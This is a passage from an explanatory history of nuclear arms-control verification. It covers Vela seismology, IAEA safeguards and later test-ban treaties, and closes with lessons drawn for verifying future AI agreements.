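| Main Soviet test site, published 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log Y (Richards and Zavales) | 4.45 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

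The two 1959 formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons, where Blanca provided data, but differ by 0.55 magnitude units at one kiloton. The Americans concluded that about 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets first said 7,400 and finally 3,000. The formulas explain only about a threefold gap, so the two sides must also have disagreed about how many earthquakes there were.

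The later formulas show that no single count of earthquakes as strong as a one-kiloton explosion could be right everywhere, because the same yield produces a stronger signal in some places than in others. Combining those formulas with the earthquake statistics in *Identifying Seismic Events* gives nearly 9,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada, and about 2,900 at least as strong as one at the Soviet site. This is only a rough check, since magnitude scales have changed. It suggests that the Soviet scientists' total was about right for explosions on Soviet soil, though partly by luck, since they had worked from Nevada data.

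Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a ban. Latter opposed one and Bethe supported one, yet they presented the decoupling theory together. The American scientists had no instructions to stress disagreement, and there is no sign in the records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. With so few explosions to study, both sides' interpretations were defensible. The new measurements upset the 1958 agreement but were not enough to replace it, and in the short run they made a treaty harder to reach.

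Because of this uncertainty, the Americans also did not realize that the magnitude 4.75 threshold they proposed in 1960, which Moscow accepted, would have limited Soviet tests more tightly than their own. They equated it with about 20 kilotons, but it later turned out to mean about 10 in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site. There had been a hint of this in March 1960, when Soviet scientists reported that 660 tons of TNT fired underground in Kirgizia had produced a signal as strong as 5 kilotons would give under Rainier's conditions. Latter refused to accept this without more details, but Richards and Zavales think the report was about right.

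### Vela begins in the middle of the talks

The lower estimate for decoupling came from a panel of seismologists and other scientists under Lloyd Berkner, which Killian had appointed to respond to Hardtack II and to Latter's theory. The panel recommended arrays of 100 seismometers instead of 10, instruments in deep boreholes, and modern equipment for 100 to 200 existing stations around the world. It thought unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions could identify 98% of one-kiloton events. The research would cost about $18 million a year, plus $12 million in each of two years for test explosions. Before 1960, pure seismology in the United States had received about $0.7 million a year.

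The Defense Department started the programme on September 2, 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). The Advanced Research Projects Agency ran it under the name Vela, and Vela Uniform covered underground tests. In May 1960 Eisenhower announced a major expansion to support the Geneva negotiations. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, put spending at $10 million in the first year and a rate of about $66 million in the second, which made it the largest American research effort in the earth sciences. Barth estimates that government funding for seismological research rose more than thirtyfold. Counting all of Vela Uniform's spending would put the increase at nearly a hundredfold, but that money also paid for instruments and explosions.

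Vela began almost four years before the 1963 treaty was signed, when diplomats were discussing a ban on all tests, and Vela Uniform dealt with the one kind of test that the treaty permits. Popular summaries often get this order wrong. *Vela*, a web page from DARPA, the agency that ran the programme, describes it as support for the treaty and dates the first satellite launch three days after the signing. NASA's *Vela Satellites* calls the satellites "inspired by a recently signed nuclear test ban treaty".

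The research therefore came before the treaty but after the governments had begun negotiating. The negotiations were the stated reason for its largest funding increase, but the United States also wanted to know what other countries were testing. Beginning in 1961, it gave standard seismographs to stations around the world under Vela, and the network grew to about 125 stations. According to *Seismograph diplomacy*, the United States presented the instruments as a contribution to basic seismology and did not tell the host countries their full surveillance purpose.

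### What Vela found by 1963

Gnome, a 3-kiloton shot in a New Mexico salt dome on December 10, 1961, was one of the first nuclear explosions to test the new ideas. It gave a stronger signal than the 5-kiloton Logan test, although scientists had expected salt to give a weaker signal than the volcanic rock of Nevada. Stations as far away as Japan and Sweden detected it. But the attempt to locate the explosion failed badly, because seismic waves travelled through the crust at different speeds in different regions. Under inspection rules the Soviet Union had proposed, Gnome would have fallen outside the area open to inspectors. The calculated depth was about 130 kilometres, which would have classed it as an earthquake under the rules, while the true depth was about 350 metres. Seismologists could correct for such errors where they knew the local crust, but they had no test explosions of known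 position in most of the Soviet Union.

The results of 1962 were more encouraging. Seismometers in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly than those on the surface, and several of the new stations detected a French test in Algeria. But a better count of earthquakes mattered most in Washington. The old estimates of shallow Soviet earthquakes relied on records from 1932 and 1936. Newer data lowered the estimates from 100 a year to about 40 for earthquakes above magnitude 4.75, and from 600 to 170 for those above 4.0. The newer counts have held up well. *Identifying Seismic Events* gives about 183 a year above 4.0 on Soviet land.

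The findings affected American policy within weeks. The Defense Department released preliminary results on July 7, 1962. A week later Dean, the American negotiator, said at Geneva airport that international stations inside the Soviet Union might be unnecessary. The State Department told him the same day that the official position had not changed. *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by McCone, July 26*, written by the director of central intelligence, records that officials meeting that day agreed unanimously that the findings did not permit a treaty without inspections. The findings did permit a smaller monitoring system. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy* records Kennedy's understanding that the network could shrink from 180 stations to 50, and the number inside the Soviet Union from 19 to 5.

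Kennedy taped a meeting on August 1, and Naftali (2001) published the transcript in *The Presidential Recordings*. On the tape Kennedy says he understands that McNamara would now accept six inspections a year instead of 12 to 20. William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency, reports that Senator Richard Russell, who distrusted the Soviet Union, had conceded that the science probably justified some reduction. Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary, objects that there had been "no scientific breakthrough". McCone points out that the government had set up Vela to detect smaller explosions. "Now we're using the technology to reduce the system," he says. Politicians had to choose whether to use better instruments to catch smaller tests or to ask for less access. That afternoon Kennedy (1962) told reporters that the United States might need fewer inspections but could not do without them.

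This is good evidence that research changed what a government offered, but the research did not persuade everyone or solve the problem of identification. At congressional hearings in March 1963, experts said that American instruments could definitely identify only 20 of the 170 Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.0. Another 75 would show some signs of being earthquakes, and 75 would remain unidentified. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (F.A.S. Newsletter, 1963) linked the demand for seven inspections a year to these figures and to what geography and intelligence could add. In a letter in the same issue, Senator Dodd replied that methods of deception had advanced faster than methods of detection.

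### Watching the air and space

Vela contributed much less to monitoring atmospheric tests, because the United States could already detect them. Its Air Force had collected debris from Soviet explosions as intelligence work since the first one in 1949. In the autumn of 1961, two years before the first Vela satellite flew, the Atomic Energy Commission reported the dates of individual Soviet atmospheric tests.

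The Vela satellites grew out of the 1958 talks. *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (Sandia Lab News, 2023) reports that a scientific panel judged them feasible soon after the testing halt began, and that weapons laboratories started work in 1959. The first pair launched on October 16, 1963, six days after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect, and looked for explosions in space. The first pair with Earth-facing instruments that could detect explosions deep in the atmosphere launched in April 1967. Governments therefore agreed to ban tests in space before the satellites meant to detect them were in orbit. American officials knew the launch was close, which may have made the risk easier to accept.

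### The answer in the surface waves

By the early 1970s, it was clear that Romney's 1959 testimony had greatly overestimated the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that could be mistaken for explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true number at approximately zero a year, not 100 to 500. Several errors had inflated his estimate. Romney assumed about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more worldwide, but the later figure is 7,500. He thought a dense network could reliably detect events only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but the later figure is 3 to 3.5, even with fewer stations. He also underestimated the signal that explosions produce.

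Abandoning the first movement of the ground as the main test brought the largest improvement. Seismic waves often emerge so gradually from the background noise that nobody can tell whether the first movement was up or down. A downward movement on a clear record can prove that an event was an earthquake. But even if every station clearly records an upward movement, the event may still have been an earthquake whose downward movements occurred where there were no stations.

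Seismologists instead compared two kinds of waves from the same event. Body waves travel through the Earth's interior and surface waves spread along the outside. An explosion is a small, sudden source that pushes outward, and it puts most of its energy into rapid body waves. An earthquake is a slip between two large blocks of rock, and it makes much stronger slow surface waves. The method has these steps:

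1. Measure the body-wave magnitude, m<sub>b</sub>, from waves of about one cycle per second.
2. Measure the surface-wave magnitude, M<sub>s</sub>, from waves of about one cycle every 20 seconds.
3. Plot one against the other, ideally with known events from the same region. Explosions and earthquakes form separate groups.

Underground explosions can be distinguished from earthquakes by comparing surface waves with body waves, because an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong body waves. One underground test in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with equally strong body waves would have had one of about 6.1. The difference is usually smaller. In Nevada data from 1971, earthquakes produced surface waves about six times as large, on average, as explosions with the same body-wave magnitude, and the method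 worked to below magnitude 4. A later study by Sykes and colleagues found that 90% of events above magnitude 4.5 could be identified as earthquakes by their depth or their location at sea, and that the wave comparison could classify the rest.

*Identifying Seismic Events* warns that below magnitude 4.5 the surface waves, especially those from explosions, can be too weak to measure from outside the country. It estimates that a network outside the Soviet Union would leave about 18 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0 unidentified, but that a secret test would have only a one-in-ten chance of going unidentified.

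Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. Stations of the standard seismograph network in and around Eurasia would still have needed reinforcement. They think the Geneva system, if built, would have worked down to magnitude 3, about ten times better than Washington's standard. One of the first large comparisons of surface waves, covering more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions, appeared on June 1, 1963, six weeks before the Moscow talks, which was too late to influence them.

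Earlier research might therefore have mattered a great deal, because a reliable way to identify explosions from a distance would have removed much of the need for the inspections that Moscow refused. But there was a limit to how early it could have succeeded, because until Rainier seismologists had no contained underground nuclear explosion on which to check the relevant wave patterns, some of which they had noticed in quarry blasts years before. Most of the progress came after 1963, from monitoring the underground tests that the treaty allowed. Even then the comprehensive ban did not follow for decades, so poor identification cannot have been the only obstacle.

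## What other agreements show: IAEA safeguards and later test-ban treaties

### Inspection powers before inspection methods

IAEA safeguards developed in a different order from the test ban. In August 1955, scientists from six countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to discuss how a future atomic agency could stop countries from diverting its nuclear material to weapons. The Americans suggested adding radioactive tracers to the fuel, a proposal they had drafted at short notice in a hotel room. *Negotiating Verification* (Roehrlich, 2018) recounts that the talks produced no technical solution. Diplomats from twelve countries still drafted the agency's Statute the following spring.

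The IAEA Statute took effect in 1957 and gave inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that safeguards required. On paper, this was more access than inspectors would get in practice for decades. The legal authority to inspect came before the techniques for doing so. But India and the Soviet Union had secured the right of countries to join the agency without accepting safeguards, so most members could avoid them.

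Political disputes then kept the agency from using its powers. In 1958 the United States agreed that EURATOM, the atomic energy community of six Western European countries, could inspect itself. Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and worked for the agency until 1981, argues in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* that this removed any Soviet incentive to help build the safeguards system, because Moscow could not use it to watch West Germany. He writes that Canada and Japan broke the impasse by asking the agency to safeguard a single Japanese research reactor and its Canadian uranium. The agency's governing board approved rules for that reactor in January 1959.

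General safeguards rules followed on January 31, 1961, but they covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. The agency had to give a week's notice of an inspection and name the inspectors, and the host government could reject them and choose their routes. These restrictions reflected fear of espionage and disruption more than any lack of instruments. The first inspection took place in 1962, at a small Norwegian research reactor.

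### The Soviet reversal and the extension of the rules

In June 1963 the Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, voted to extend the rules to reactors of any size. He told the surprised board that Moscow had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer attributes the change partly to better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis and Soviet regret at having helped China toward a bomb, but thinks the main cause was concern about West Germany's nuclear programme. He mentions no advance in measurement that could explain the change.

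With both superpowers in favour, a working group rewrote the whole system within a year. The new rules covered reactors of all sizes in 1965, and the agency extended them to plants that reprocess used fuel in 1966 and plants that make fuel in 1968. The agency first tried out inspection at a reprocessing plant in 1967, a year after it adopted rules for such plants. Ten inspectors at West Valley, New York, followed ten tons of used fuel through the plant and accounted for more than 99.7% of the material.

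Larger plants would need better measurements. Inspectors can count fuel rods in a reactor, but in a reprocessing plant the material is dissolved in liquid. From 1967 to 1969, experts advising the agency developed the idea of dividing a country's nuclear industry into "material balance areas". For each area, inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for:

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{receipts}) - (\text{shipments} + \text{closing stock})$$

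If an area starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 50 and ships 40, it should hold 110. If inspectors find 109, the missing kilogram may be stuck in the pipes, result from a measurement error or have been diverted to a weapons laboratory. At a plant that separated 4,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 0.3% would be 12 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb, so even accurate accounting could miss a bomb's worth of plutonium at a large plant.

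### What Karlsruhe contributed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty left open how the safeguards would work, so governments accepted the duty before they knew its details. When it entered into force on March 5, 1970, the countries that had already ratified it had 180 days to start negotiating safeguards agreements and another 18 months to finish.

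Research had nevertheless influenced the treaty's wording. The preamble endorses using instruments to check the flow of nuclear material at "certain strategic points". Fischer reports that people credited Wolf Häfele and Karl Wirtz of the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre in West Germany with many such ideas. Their approach treated a country's nuclear industry as a system through which material flows, so inspectors who measured the flow at well-chosen points would not need access to the whole plant.

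Between June 1970 and March 1971, a committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the model safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153. The leading industrial countries without nuclear weapons drew on the Karlsruhe analysis to argue for a more systematic approach than the 1965 rules. The EURATOM countries got routine inspections limited to agreed strategic points and to nuclear material, excluding equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted wider access and secured the agency's right to make its own measurements instead of only checking how a government kept its accounts.

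This is good evidence that research shaped the rules, partly by making inspection less intrusive. Coe and Vaynman's theory identifies exposure to inspectors as the obstacle to many agreements. But West Germany had an industry to protect and would have wanted limits on inspectors even without the Karlsruhe research, which gave it a technically respectable way to ask for them. In the 1960s, the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States had also begun developing instruments to measure nuclear material, but its influence on the 1971 text is harder to trace.

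Politics also decided the final concessions. Japan and the five EURATOM members without nuclear weapons would not ratify the treaty until they knew what inspections they would face. They obtained special arrangements that gave their own inspectors a larger role. The agency's negotiators justified the arrangements on technical grounds, which Fischer calls "a convenient fiction". The five European countries ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

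### Why nobody looked for secret sites

The 1971 system checked what governments declared. It had little capacity to find a plant that a government had not declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, collects four explanations from specialists:

- Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them.
- They thought that most countries would find it too difficult to build a complete secret fuel cycle.
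- Governments would not have accepted inspectors with far-reaching access.
- The agency had no good method of finding undeclared plants.

Baker warns that the specialists offer little evidence for these explanations. Roehrlich's account of the committee supports the explanation about access. South Africa proposed confining inspectors to material that governments had reported. Most delegations objected, and the final text allowed special inspections when something looked wrong. But the committee limited the agency to the minimum information it needed, and the American Myron Kratzer failed to win it broader access to information. Many delegates said they wanted a "climate of confidence", and the agency almost never used special inspections afterwards.

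Western governments knew about the problem well before this omission. In the 1940s, they rejected a Soviet plan for periodic inspections because it would not detect secret weapons programmes. By 1971, they had accepted a system with much the same weakness.

Iraq showed that safeguards could account correctly for the nuclear material they covered and still miss a weapons programme. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in several ways and to design a bomb. Some of the work had gone on in buildings next to ones that the IAEA inspected. Iraq's safeguards agreement had been in force since 1972, and the weapon-usable material it covered was still there, untouched.

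This time a political shock came first. The IAEA then began using existing powers it had neglected, such as taking environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work. From 1992, inspectors in Iraq surveyed rivers, lakes and canals for signs of hidden nuclear plants. The new legal agreement, the Model Additional Protocol, came last, in 1997. Countries that accept it must report more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker notes that reforms the agency's members could adopt by majority vote spread faster than those each country had to ratify.

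### Do strong systems need weak beginnings?

Baker finds that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control all grew out of weaker ones. Safeguards expanded from research reactors to all declared material and then to the search for undeclared sites. The first US–Soviet limits on missiles relied on satellites. The INF Treaty of 1987 introduced inspections for shorter-range missiles, and the two countries later applied inspections to their long-range forces. Test-ban monitoring grew from national sensors to an international network. Baker, who did the work as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, concludes that states should build a limited verification system for AI early and design it so that they can strengthen it quickly.

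The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that a weak system leads to a strong one. Safeguards kept the same basic gap for two decades, and Baker himself lists Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria as having built secret facilities under the older type of agreement. A weak system can give governments both experience with inspectors and false reassurance. The early rules clearly did provide a staff, a legal framework and a record of tolerable inspections, all available when the shock came.

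The performance of the strongest systems is also hard to judge. Baker knows of no major failure by any of them, but they have faced few serious attempts to cheat. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the Additional Protocol.

### Twenty years of preparation for a full test ban

Supporters of early research have a better precedent in the Group of Scientific Experts. Two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left a 1973 expert meeting convinced that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. The disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group as a permanent body on July 22, 1976, eighteen years before negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began. Its task was to design a worldwide seismic network, the links to carry its data and the centres to analyse them. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes three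 large trials from a member's point of view.

| Trial | What stations sent | How the experts analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Brief measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, mostly over the world's weather-data network | At experimental data centres |
| 1991 | The same measurements plus recordings of the full signal, over faster links | At four centres, in Australia, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States |
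| 1995–2000 | Data from a planned 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations, later joined by sensors for sound waves and radioactive particles | At one prototype centre in Arlington, Virginia |

The treaty adopted much of this design. It provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations that send data to one international centre in Vienna. The centre took over the Arlington software in stages, finishing in early 2002. Many of the scientists later worked for the treaty organisation or for national delegations to it. The third trial began a year after the negotiations did, so by then scientists and diplomats were working in parallel.

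Some of the progress had little to do with the group. In the 1970s it planned to send reports by telex at 80 bits a second, while today's network carries 36 gigabytes a day. A group that started in 1990 would have had better communications, but not the trained people or the practice of running a common system across Cold War lines.

The group's work did not bring about the test-ban negotiations that began in 1994. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had held talks on a full ban from 1977 to 1980 and failed, even though seismic monitoring had been good enough since the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales. The 1994 negotiations began after the Cold War had ended and both Washington and Moscow had stopped testing. The research then gave negotiators a system that had already worked in trials, which probably saved them years.

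The CTBT's monitoring network has not been enough to secure the treaty's ratification. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the treaty was still not in force in April 2026. All 44 named countries must ratify it, including the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999. The network already operates and has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

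### A treaty signed before the two sides agreed how to check it

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty followed nearly the opposite course. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974, agreeing to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but did not ratify it until 1990. The limit applied to yield, which analysts using distant seismometers could only infer from magnitude.

The later formulas for the Soviet and Nevada test sites show how far wrong that inference could go. A permitted Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of

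$$4.45 + 0.75 \log 150 \approx 6.08$$

An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would solve 3.92 + 0.81 log Y = 6.08 and get a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American analysts adjusted somewhat for the difference but disagreed about how much to adjust. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations and wanted better verification before it would ratify.

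In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses recorded how fast it shortened. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the speed gave an estimate of the yield that did not depend on how seismic waves travelled through the Earth. A new protocol in June 1990 allowed such measurements, and the treaty entered into force that December.

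In this case, technical work probably did help remove an obstacle that a government had named. But the Soviet Union had to let American scientists and equipment into a nuclear test site, which was itself a large political change. Both governments had also said in 1976 that they would respect the limit without ratification. The experiment therefore helps explain why the treaty entered into force in 1990, but not why the two countries agreed to the limit.

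### The agreements nobody counts

All these cases ended in at least a signed text. Governments often sign agreements with no verification at all. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) classified 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a duty to report or a forum for complaints. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

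These figures are evidence against the idea that governments always need verification before they sign. They don't show that governments would sign without it where undetected cheating could be disastrous, because the count weighs minor and major agreements equally. The study came out of a two-day research event, and its categories need checking. For example, it lists the SALT missile agreements among the achievements of independent inspection, although they relied only on national technical means. Scores of verification intensity also depend partly on judgement. In *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), from the same event, readers can change the weight of each feature, which changes the ranking.

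A database of agreements also omits those that governments failed to reach, which can mislead anyone using it to judge the effect of research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments funded verification research on 40 proposals but not on 10 others, and that one in five proposals in each group became a treaty. Eight of the ten resulting treaties would have had research behind them. Someone who studied only the treaties might credit research with their success, even though it had made no difference. The omission can also make research look less important than it was, since the missing cases may include proposals that failed for lack of a good way to verify compliance.

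The Trilateral Initiative is one of the missing cases. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how the agency could monitor plutonium from surplus weapons without learning how the weapons were made. Inspectors needed to know that a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium, but a full measurement could have revealed secrets. The partners developed a system that measures the contents behind an "information barrier" and shows the inspector only whether they meet agreed criteria.

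Mayhew and colleagues, one of whom took part in the initiative, report that it lost political momentum. The partners never fully settled how to prove to inspectors that the host had not rigged the equipment to give the answer it wanted. They also had no agreed test of when a country had given up its material irreversibly, and they had dealt only with plutonium. Neither country ever placed material under the system. Britain and Norway began joint work on verifying the dismantling of warheads in 2007, and from 2015 they continued it with the United States and Sweden, again using information barriers.
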